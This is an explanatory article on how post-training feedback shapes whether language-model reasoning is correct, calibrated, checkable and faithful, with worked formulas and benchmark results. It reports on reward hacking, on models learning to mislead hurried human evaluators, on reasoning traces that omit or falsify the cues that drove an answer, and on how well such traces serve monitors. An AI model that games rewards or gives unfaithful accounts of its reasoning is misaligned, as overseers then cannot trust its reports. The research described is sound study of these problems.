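# How Feedback on Reasoning Affects Whether a Model's Outputs Can Be Trusted

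## What feedback can a model's reasoning receive?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web. At this stage the model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions, so the developers train it further in a phase called post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, have it produce its own answers, score these, and adjust the model to make text like the high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are feedback, and so are any comments that a person or another program adds to them.

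Much of what current models write is reasoning, such as a calculation, a chain of deductions, or an argument for one option over another. Readers use it to decide whether to believe the answer, and developers can grade it. Whether grading makes the output more trustworthy depends on which text the grader looks at and what earns a high score. It also depends on what "trustworthy" means, since the word covers several properties and an output can have one without the others.

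### Trace, explanation, answer

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, includes an example of a user asking DeepSeek R1, a model released in January 2025, for a short poem about a goldfish. R1 first writes several paragraphs of notes about bowls, fins and rhyme between special tags, then writes the poem. The notes are a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. The final answer is what the user asked for, such as a poem, a number or a program.

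An explanation consists of the reasons the model gives the reader for its answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and write an explanation arguing for its choice. In models without a separate trace, the same text serves as both reasoning and explanation. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) studied grade-school mathematics solutions of this kind, each a list of steps whose last line states the answer.

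A developer can grade any of the three texts and ignore the others, but the grade also affects text the grader did not read. The usual methods attach one score to everything the model wrote in reply to a prompt. If the model wrote a trace first, training ordinarily adjusts the probability of the trace's tokens too, even when the grader read only the last line.

### Training on preferences

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists demonstrations, ratings, critiques, comments in ordinary language and comparisons as forms of feedback. Preference training uses comparisons to move a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and Lambert treats their recipe, described in *Training language models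 to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), as canonical.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which gave a starting model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, and each pair records that a person preferred output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ for prompt $x$.

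From these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a language model whose last layer they had replaced so that it returns a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and an output. The fit relies on an old statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one output depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

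Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

If the preferred output scores two points above the other, the formula gives it an 88% chance of winning and the loss is small, about 0.13. The loss rises to about 2.13 if it scores two points below, and fitting then raises its score relative to the other's. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so this kind of reward has no natural zero. Because it only ranks outputs against each other, the better of two false answers can score well.

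In the last stage the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to raise the expected score, minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the outputs the model now writes, so it grows as the model moves away from the starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this change. With $\beta = 0.1$, an output that has become a hundred times more likely than under the starting model loses about 0.46 points of reward.

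The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that it keeps the outputs varied, whereas optimising for reward alone could collapse them onto a few high-scoring answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the logarithm in the penalty grows without limit as the starting model's probability for an output approaches zero, which keeps the optimiser away from gibberish that happens to score well. The penalty protects much less against a fluent, confident and false paragraph, because the starting model may well have assigned it a fairly high probability.

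A high score does not guarantee that an output is true. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the contractors, the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth about 70% of the time, which is about as well as the agreement among contractors allows. But contractors can agree that an output is better even if it is false, and during training the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user first. The researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

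### Other ways to use or replace the score

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solved for the reward, it says that $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and this term cancels when one subtracts the score of one output from that of another. Put into the Bradley–Terry loss, the expression leaves a loss on the language model itself:

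$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did as well as the longer procedure or better. Both methods use the same human judgements, including any mistakes in them.

Best-of-N selection applies feedback without changing any model. The system writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. As N grows, the selected answer depends more on the reward model's scores, including their errors.

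When a program can check the result, developers don't need a reward model trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A checking function replaces the reward model and returns a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. In Lambert's example, the model puts its final number in a marked box, and a short rule extracts the number and compares it with the reference, regardless of how the model arrived at it. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on inputs with known outputs. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the drift penalty in such training, partly because a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model. Checkers still make mistakes, and *Reinforcement Learning with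 Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models them as accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some right ones.

RLVR uses outcome feedback, a score that depends only on the final answer, whereas process feedback scores the individual steps. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first step that either stated something incorrect or would have to be undone to reach the right solution. They labelled every earlier step as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Such labels can be used to train a process reward model (PRM), which predicts a score for each step of a new solution. The labels are expensive, and not clear-cut even for school arithmetic. The researchers discarded about 20% of theirs because some annotators agreed too little with their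 colleagues and some problems were ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions.

Finally, a person can explain in words what is wrong. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model receives its own first attempt and a written criticism of it, then produces several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the criticism, and the researchers train a model on it. Written criticism carries more information than a numerical score, but it helps only if the model can use it. On a simple test that involved removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest succeeded 1% of the time.

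### A right answer from two wrong steps

A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each, 15 rolls burn, and she sells the rest for 2 euros apiece. How much money does she take in? The answer is 138 euros. Suppose a model given this problem writes the three steps below.

| The model's step | Correct result of that step | Step judged by itself | Solution correct so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 74 | 84 | wrong | no |
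| 74 − 15 = 69 | 59 | wrong | no |
| 69 × 2 = 138 | 138 | right | no |

The first line drops a carried ten, the second fails to borrow one, and the two errors cancel. An answer checker extracts 138, finds that it matches the correct answer, and gives full reward. A step grader marks the first line wrong. If it judges each step by itself, it marks the third line correct, but under the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues, no step after the first major mistake counts as correct.

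A hurried human's feedback is harder to predict. She will catch the error if she multiplies 7 by 12 in her head, but with forty more solutions to get through, she may see a tidy layout and a sensible total, and approve. If she is comparing this solution with a terse but sound one that also ends in 138, she may well choose by appearance, and a reward model fitted to many such choices will learn to score appearance. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which evaluators approved flawed responses that were assertive or long. In their pilot study, people judging a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it, while the benchmark averaged 34 tests per problem.

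Training on many varied problems discourages errors that happen to cancel out. If 12 rolls had burned instead of 15, the dropped ten would have led to a wrong total and no reward. How much protection this gives depends on how easily wrong reasoning can reach the right answer. That rarely happens when the answer is a whole number, but a guess between two options is right half the time. Even in school arithmetic the problem was not negligible. Uesato and colleagues give 14% as the best earlier figure for the share of right-answer solutions that contained at least one wrong step. They count these errors separately because anyone with the answer key can discard solutions with wrong answers, but can't use it to detect wrong steps in a solution whose answer is right.

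Reward hacking occurs when training teaches a model to get a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The standard example, which Wen and colleagues repeat, is a program that learned to play a boat game by circling and hitting the same target over and over. For language models, they distinguish three quantities. The first is the reward that developers want to maximise, such as correctness, which careful experts without a time limit can establish at great expense. The second is the rating that an ordinary evaluator gives in a few minutes. The third is the score used in training, usually a reward model's imitation of that rating. Training raises the third, but whether the first also rises depends on how well the evaluator's rating reflects the developers' intended reward and how well the training score reflects the rating. A reward model that imitates evaluators also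 inherits their weaknesses.

### Four things "trustworthy" can mean

An output is correct if its final answer is true or does what the task required. A model is calibrated if, across many answers, its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Reasoning is checkable if it gives a reader enough to test the answer and find any mistake. It is faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

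A response can easily be correct but badly calibrated or unfaithful. Suppose a user asks whether 391 is prime and mentions that he suspects it is not. The model replies that 391 is not prime, because 17 × 23 = 391, and that it is 60% sure. The answer is correct, and the user can check it by multiplying. But if the model is right 95% of the time when it claims 60% confidence, it is badly calibrated. And if it answered "not prime" only because of the user's remark and added the multiplication afterwards as support, its stated reason is valid but unfaithful, because that reason did not lead it to the answer.

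Another model divides 391 by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, gets a remainder each time, and answers "prime", giving exactly these results as its reason. Its reasoning is faithful and checkable, but the answer is wrong, and a reader who checks the reasoning will see that the model stopped one prime too early. A model can even be calibrated with none of the other properties. If it picks at random among four options, makes up a reason, and gives 25% confidence each time, it will be well calibrated over a long quiz but wrong on about three questions in four.

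The kinds of feedback serve these properties unevenly. An answer checker rewards correctness, but in its basic form it gives the same reward for a right answer at 60% confidence as for one at 99%. Step grading affects whether a reader can follow and check the work. Preference feedback rewards whatever the evaluators noticed and liked, which may include any or none of the four properties. None of the feedback described so far specifically rewards faithfulness.

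### What a grader of text cannot see

A reward model computes $r(x,y)$ from a prompt and an output, a checker uses the same material, and a PRM scores a step given the prompt and the steps before it. If two different computations inside a model produce the same text, they therefore receive the same score, and the score cannot lead training to favour one over the other. The drift penalty does not distinguish them either, since it depends only on how probable each text is. For example, a model that factors 391 and a model that takes the user's hint and then looks for a factorisation to support it can write the same two lines.

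Ouyang and colleagues did not measure honesty directly, because they would have had to compare what the model wrote with what it "believed", and they saw no way to infer beliefs from a black box. Instead, they measured truthfulness by counting how often the model made up information on tasks where the prompt contained everything it needed, and by testing it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that have common false answers. They conceded that this captured only a small part of what truthfulness means.

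Feedback on text can still affect the underlying process. When a problem is too long for the model to solve without writing anything down, it does part of the calculation in the written steps, so rewarding the right answer favours steps that lead to it. But the score is not enough to determine how much the answer depends on those steps, because a model can write the same text whether or not it uses that text to calculate the answer.

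## How is the quality of reasoning measured?

Researchers cannot tell from the text alone how a model reached its answer, so they test faithfulness by changing the prompt or the trace and observing the effect on the answer. They can judge two other properties, step validity and sufficiency, from the text itself. Reasoning has step validity if each step is correct and follows from what came before, and it is sufficient if a reader could reach the answer from the reasoning alone.

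### Finding the first wrong step

To judge step validity on a large scale, researchers need a grader that can find mistakes and a way to measure how well it finds them. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve language models wrote to mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to Olympiad level. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each. The grader being tested reads the problem and the numbered steps, then returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. Numbering starts at 0, so the right output for the baker's solution, which goes wrong in its first line, is 0.

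A step counts as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, or a missing condition or justification. The task stops at the first error because later steps can be correct in themselves but still depend on a mistake. *MPBench* (2025), a later benchmark for problems that mix text and images, also tests whether graders can find every error in a solution.

Suppose a grader names the exact step in a share $a$ of the flawed solutions and correctly approves a share $b$ of the sound ones. Its score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

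$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A grader that approves everything has $b=1$ and $a=0$, so it scores zero. A grader that judges 90% of sound solutions correctly but only 30% of flawed ones scores 45%, compared with a plain average of 60%. F1 usually combines precision and recall elsewhere in machine learning, so ProcessBench scores can't be compared with F1 scores from other tests.

The best grader that Zheng and colleagues tried in late 2024 was o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which averaged 87.9%. GPT-4o scored 61.9%, and the best PRM that other groups had released scored 42.1%. That PRM scored 70.8% on school arithmetic but only 21.0% on the hardest problems. These models are long outdated, but researchers still use the test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports F1 in the same form, including a very low score for a PRM trained on automatically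 generated labels.

Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for school arithmetic, 18.8% and 32.2% of those for two sets of competition problems, and 51.8% of those for the hardest set. An answer checker would therefore have given full reward to more flawed solutions than sound ones in the hardest set. The models that wrote the solutions date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the percentages rose with difficulty for every model in the study.

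On the hardest problems, experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics often disagreed about where a solution went wrong, even with a reference solution to consult. Among the flawed solutions that the researchers kept from the hardest set, the first three experts had agreed on the location of the error in only 47.8%. The researchers added a fourth and a fifth expert where necessary, and discarded the solution if no three of them agreed. This removed about 30% of all solutions, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to judge. Zheng and colleagues concede that some of the remaining labels may be wrong.

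### Counting only sound successes

Pass@K, a common measure of problem-solving, gives a model K attempts at each problem and counts a success if at least one has the right answer. This rewards lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among four options will succeed on 99% of questions when K is 16. Even if the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing succeeds about 64% of the time when K is 1,024.

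Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter version called CoT-Pass@K. It counts a success only if at least one of the K outputs has both a right answer and logically accurate, complete reasoning. The baker's solution would count towards Pass@K but not CoT-Pass@K. If six of a model's ten outputs have the right answer, and only two of those six also have sound reasoning, a random draw of four outputs has a 99.5% chance of including a right answer but a 67% chance of including one with sound reasoning. The choice of measure affects what researchers conclude about training, and Wen, Liu and colleagues use the stricter one to argue that RLVR does improve reasoning.

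Wen, Liu and colleagues could not read all this reasoning by hand, so they used a model with 8 billion parameters to judge it and checked a sample of its verdicts themselves. A lenient judge is more of a problem when K is large. If a hundred outputs reach the right answer by unsound reasoning, and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly approving each one, there is an 87% chance that it will approve at least one (assuming that its errors are independent). A judge that is good enough when K is 1 may therefore be far too lenient when K is 1,000. Wen, Liu and colleagues call for benchmarks that test how reliable such judges are. ProcessBench partly meets this need, and the low scores of many graders on its hardest problems are a reason for caution.

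### Could a reader get there from the reasoning alone?

Whether a model's reasoning steps are valid doesn't settle how clearly they show a reader where the answer came from, since valid steps can be vague and faulty ones clear. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this clarity with a test they call Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). They delete the answer from a trace $t$ wherever it appears word for word, which leaves an edited trace $t'$. A second model, the verifier, then predicts the answer twice, once from the question $q$ and the edited trace and once from the edited trace alone. SR is 1 if $\hat y(t')=\hat y(q,t')$, where $\hat y$ is the verifier's prediction, and 0 otherwise.

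If the two predictions match, the trace already contained whatever the verifier needed from the question. The average over many traces gives a rate between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model answers the baker's problem with "multiply the trays by the rolls, take off the burnt ones, multiply by the price". This plan is valid but contains no numbers. A verifier that has the question will work out 138, but without the question it has no numbers to calculate with, so SR is 0. The faulty solution from before gets an SR of 1, although two of its three steps are wrong. Once the researchers have deleted 138, its last line reads "69 × 2 =", which the verifier can complete without the question. With the question, it may complete the same line or solve the problem properly, and it gets 138 either way.

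Yu and colleagues describe SR as permissive, because a trace can score 1 without containing every necessary step. A trace could even score 1 by copying out the question, since a strong verifier would then solve the problem by itself. A low score is more informative, because it means that the verifier could not recover from the trace what it could work out from the question. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as their verifier and report that the choice of strong model made little difference. But a strong model can fill gaps that would stop many human readers, so a high SR does not guarantee that a person could follow the reasoning.

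### Cutting the trace short

A trace can pass all of these tests without having affected the answer. One way to check is to make the model answer halfway through its reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the second half made no difference to it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the traces of Anthropic's Claude models, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

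Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), the other measure that Yu and colleagues introduced, turns truncation into a single number. They cut a trace of $T$ tokens after each token $k$, force the model to answer, and record $p_k$, the probability it gives to the answer it reached after the full trace. They then compare each $p_k$ with the final probability $p_T$ and average the results:

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

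Bernoulli($p$) describes an event that happens with probability $p$, in this case the model giving that answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two events of this kind it is

$$\mathrm{JS}=H\!\left(\tfrac{p_k+p_T}{2}\right)-\tfrac12\big(H(p_k)+H(p_T)\big),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 (when the two probabilities are equal) to 1 (when one is 0 and the other is 1). Suppose a trace has four tokens, and the probability of the final answer rises as follows.

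| Tokens kept | Probability of the final answer | Divergence from the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.344 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.344 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 |

The CIR of this trace is the average of the last column, about 0.21. If the probability were 0.9 after every token, every term would be zero, and so would CIR. The model would have settled on its answer by the first token, and the rest of the trace would not have changed it. Yu and colleagues showed that RLVR does not reliably improve CIR or SR.

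Because CIR is an average over positions, it depends on when the decisive step comes. If the probability in a ten-token trace jumps from 0.25 to 0.9 at the second token and stays there while the model checks its work, CIR is 0.03. If the same jump comes at the tenth token, CIR is 0.31, although the reasoning moved the answer by the same amount. A low value can also mean that the question was easy. A high value shows only that the text affected the answer, so a bad argument that leads the model to a false conclusion will also produce a high CIR.

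Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used the same idea to detect shortcuts. In some experiments they put the correct answer into the prompt, openly or in disguise, and in others they trained a model with a faulty answer checker. They counted a response as a shortcut if its answer passed only when the hint or fault was present. After each reasoning step, they measured how far the model's probabilities had concentrated on a few possible answers, which tended to happen early in shortcut responses. For a small model solving mathematics problems with disguised hints, their method reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.90, while GPT-4o, which read only the written reasoning, reached 0.62. On code problems with an open hint, both scored about 0.63. A model's internal probabilities can therefore reveal shortcuts that are not visible in its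 text, but not in every setting.

### Planting a cue

Truncation can show that a trace affected the answer, but not whether the trace left out something else that did. Researchers use cue tests to check for such omissions. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researcher asks again and adds a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model now answers C, the researcher infers that the cue changed the answer and checks whether the trace mentions the professor. The usual score is the share of these switched answers whose traces mention the cue.

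Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the correct option was always in the same position in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked whichever option was in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the order of the options. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the logic of the experiment. Turpin and colleagues compared similar cases that differed in the cue. The cue changed the answers but didn't appear in any of the traces, so the question must have influenced the answer by some route other than the written reasoning.

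Those models had no special training in reasoning. An early 2025 research note, *Inference time compute more faithful*, found that two reasoning models mentioned the cues that swayed them much more reliably than six ordinary models, which often mentioned them close to 0% of the time. But when Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue later that year, both models usually left out the cue that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

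In 2026, Young repeated this test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The cue influenced the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. In those runs, the rate at which the trace acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged a user's stated opinion 53.9% of the time, but cues that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement when they write for the reader, though the gap could also arise because final answers are shorter and leave out many things. In either case, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn of the cue.

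Where a cue appears makes a difference too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, gave fifteen open-weight models requests along with evidence of a preference, such as political leanings. They put this evidence either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as a batch of emails. They counted a trace only if it stated the decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not if it merely mentioned the cue. All fifteen models stated this decision less often when the preference came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, even though the text of the cue was the same. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it directly.

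These percentages exclude cases where the cue has no effect. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their correct answer in 67–76% of cases despite a misleading cue. Earlier work had treated such cases as faithful by default, but many models did not mention the cue in them either. Whether they should have is debatable, because a model has left out part of its reasoning if it considered the professor's opinion and rejected it, but has nothing to report if it ignored the opinion.

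### What does an unmentioned cue prove?

Barez and colleagues take the results of cue tests as evidence that traces are often unfaithful. They call an explanation faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision, though it need not record every internal computation. A cue that switched the answer was clearly an important factor, so a trace that omits it is unfaithful. They have made this argument since *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, because other researchers rely so heavily on traces. In the 2026 version, they estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought make claims that depend on the trace reflecting what the model computed.

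Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation of several steps that ended in 4. When the researchers traced its internal computations, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. The written derivation was therefore a false account of how the model got its answer, not just an incomplete one.

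Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that cue tests can't tell these two failings apart. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, and any account of it in words has to leave things out. In their own cue tests on three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with a trace that did not name the cue. When they replaced the whole of each such trace with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also altered the model's weights so that it unlearned single reasoning steps. For one model, unlearning some step changed the answer in at least half of the traces they could test this way. Many traces that failed the cue test thus contained reasoning connected to the answer.

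Their most direct evidence comes from swapping traces. Let $x$ be the plain question and $c$ the trace the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the cue, $c_h$ the trace written under its influence, and $p_h$ the probability of the answer that the cue suggests. They measured two effects:

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big].$$

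To measure the direct effect, they add the cue to the question but keep the trace the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the cue out of the question but insert the trace the model wrote after seeing it. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the traces never named the professor. They conclude that a trace can carry part of a cue's influence without mentioning the cue, and is not always a justification added afterwards.

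This shows that the text affects the answer, but not whether it gives the true reason for it. If a model sees the professor's opinion and then writes a biased argument for C, that argument will influence its answer, and the experiment will register an indirect effect. The reader still won't know that the professor's opinion prompted the argument. Barez and colleagues would call that unfaithful, whereas Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete, so part of their disagreement is about what "unfaithful" should cover.

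Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question, reasoning that if a model omits the cue only because it runs out of room, some traces should mention it. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of sixteen traces did so was close to 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50% for the other two models. For two less conspicuous kinds of cue, the chance hardly rose as more traces were sampled. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because a user normally sees only one trace, and an independent 13% chance per trace would produce at least one mention among sixteen 89% of the time. The researchers anticipate the objection that this is cherry-picking and answer that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of cue. But if a model mentions a cue once in a thousand traces, the chance of a mention among sixteen is still under 2%, so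 the growth would be too small to notice.

Another objection is that the cues are easy to use. A reply in the forum thread *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* points out that a model can copy a suggested answer without any written reasoning, so its failure to mention the cue tells us little about tasks that it can't do without writing things down. This is consistent with Anthropic's own cue tests, in which the models seldom used the unfaithful traces to reach their answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the matter directly in August 2025. Its *June August 2025 progress report* says that when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use. A trace can therefore be informative to a monitor even if it fails stricter tests of faithfulness.

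The results of Gema and colleagues limit this reassurance. Their models stated a decision to follow a preference less often when they had to infer it from emails or browsing history than when a summary spelled it out, even though inferring it seems to call for written reasoning. Such inferences may be easy enough to make without writing anything. The researchers also used two models as monitors. Reading the trace detectably helped the stronger one, GPT-5.6-Luna, when the preference was in the user's message, but not when it came from a tool.

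When a trace leaves out a cue that changed the answer, a reader can't learn from it what decided the answer, though the reasons it does give may also have had an influence. That omission is a serious problem by itself for a user who wants to know why a model recommended one product over another. METR's finding is more reassuring for a developer who worries about long, complicated plans, as long as the model really can't form those plans without writing them down.

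### Judges, and how convincing the text looks

Most of these numbers depend on a model that reads traces and classifies them. Zaman and Srivastava report that their judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%. Accuracy can be much higher than precision and recall when few traces mention the cue. For example, if 16 of 100 traces mention it, and the judge finds 5 of them, misses 11, and wrongly flags 9 others, it classifies 80 traces correctly even though 9 of its 14 positive verdicts are wrong. The researchers repeated two of their tests using only traces without any of the cue's words, and their findings held.

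Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces: a search for set phrases, a search combined with model judges, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The resulting faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For cues that expressed the user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. In the study by Gema and colleagues, a second judge confirmed the main patterns but gave higher rates for every model and changed some of the rankings. Comparing results from one judge within one study is therefore safer than comparing percentages from different studies.

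The easiest way to measure reasoning quality is to ask people or models how good the reasoning seems. This measures plausibility, which is how convincing a reader finds the reasoning, whether or not it is valid or faithful. A cue test can also end up measuring plausibility. Zaman and Srivastava note that researchers may count a trace as faithful because it mentions a cue they expected to see, even if that cue did not drive the decision.

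| Measure | What it tests | What it misses | How grading goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the first wrong step (ProcessBench F1) | Whether a grader can locate invalid steps | Errors after the first, and whether the model used the steps | Experts disagree on the hardest problems |
| CoT-Pass@K | Whether a right answer comes with valid reasoning | Whether that reasoning produced the answer | At large K, a lenient judge lets unsound reasoning through |
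| SR | Whether the trace alone points to the answer | Wrong steps, and gaps that a strong verifier can fill | The verifier may solve the problem by itself |
| Truncation tests and CIR | Whether the answer depends on the trace | False steps and omitted causes; CIR also gives little credit to a decisive early step | There is no judge, but being cut off may change how the model answers |
| Cue tests | Whether the trace reports a known influence | Influences that nobody planted, and reasons that mattered alongside the cue | Judges disagree about what counts as a mention |
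| Plausibility ratings | How convincing the reasoning seems | Validity and faithfulness | Raters may reward length, confidence and tidy layout |

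## Does training on human preferences make answers more correct or only more convincing?

Preference training makes a model more likely to write answers that people approve of. Because people miss some errors, training can do this by making errors harder to notice as well as by making more answers correct. Wen and colleagues tested whether training makes errors harder to notice by giving evaluators a few minutes to judge outputs whose correctness was already known. They found that it does, but researchers who later examined their code dispute what the result shows about ordinary preference training.

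### Two ways to gain approval

Wen and colleagues hypothesize that training can raise both the training score ($R^{\text{train}}$) and the score a hurried evaluator would give ($R^{\text{human}}$) while true correctness ($R^*$) stays the same, for example by teaching the model to write rhetoric that misleads readers.

Most known cases of reward hacking exploit only the training score. In one case, a summariser trained to maximise word overlap with reference summaries wrote barely readable text, which anyone could see was bad. Misleading people is harder, because whatever raises the training score must also convince evaluators who take no part in the training. It is also more harmful, because people can't reject an error they haven't noticed.

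Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $t$ the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve, and $f$ the share of wrong outputs that they approve, called the false positive rate. The overall approval rate is then

$$A = c\,t + (1-c)\,f.$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and evaluators approve 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then 55%. If training raises the share of right answers to 70% and changes nothing else, the approval rate rises to 61%. It also rises to 61% if the share of right answers stays at half but evaluators now approve 52% of the wrong ones. A developer who sees only the overall approval rate can't tell these two cases apart.

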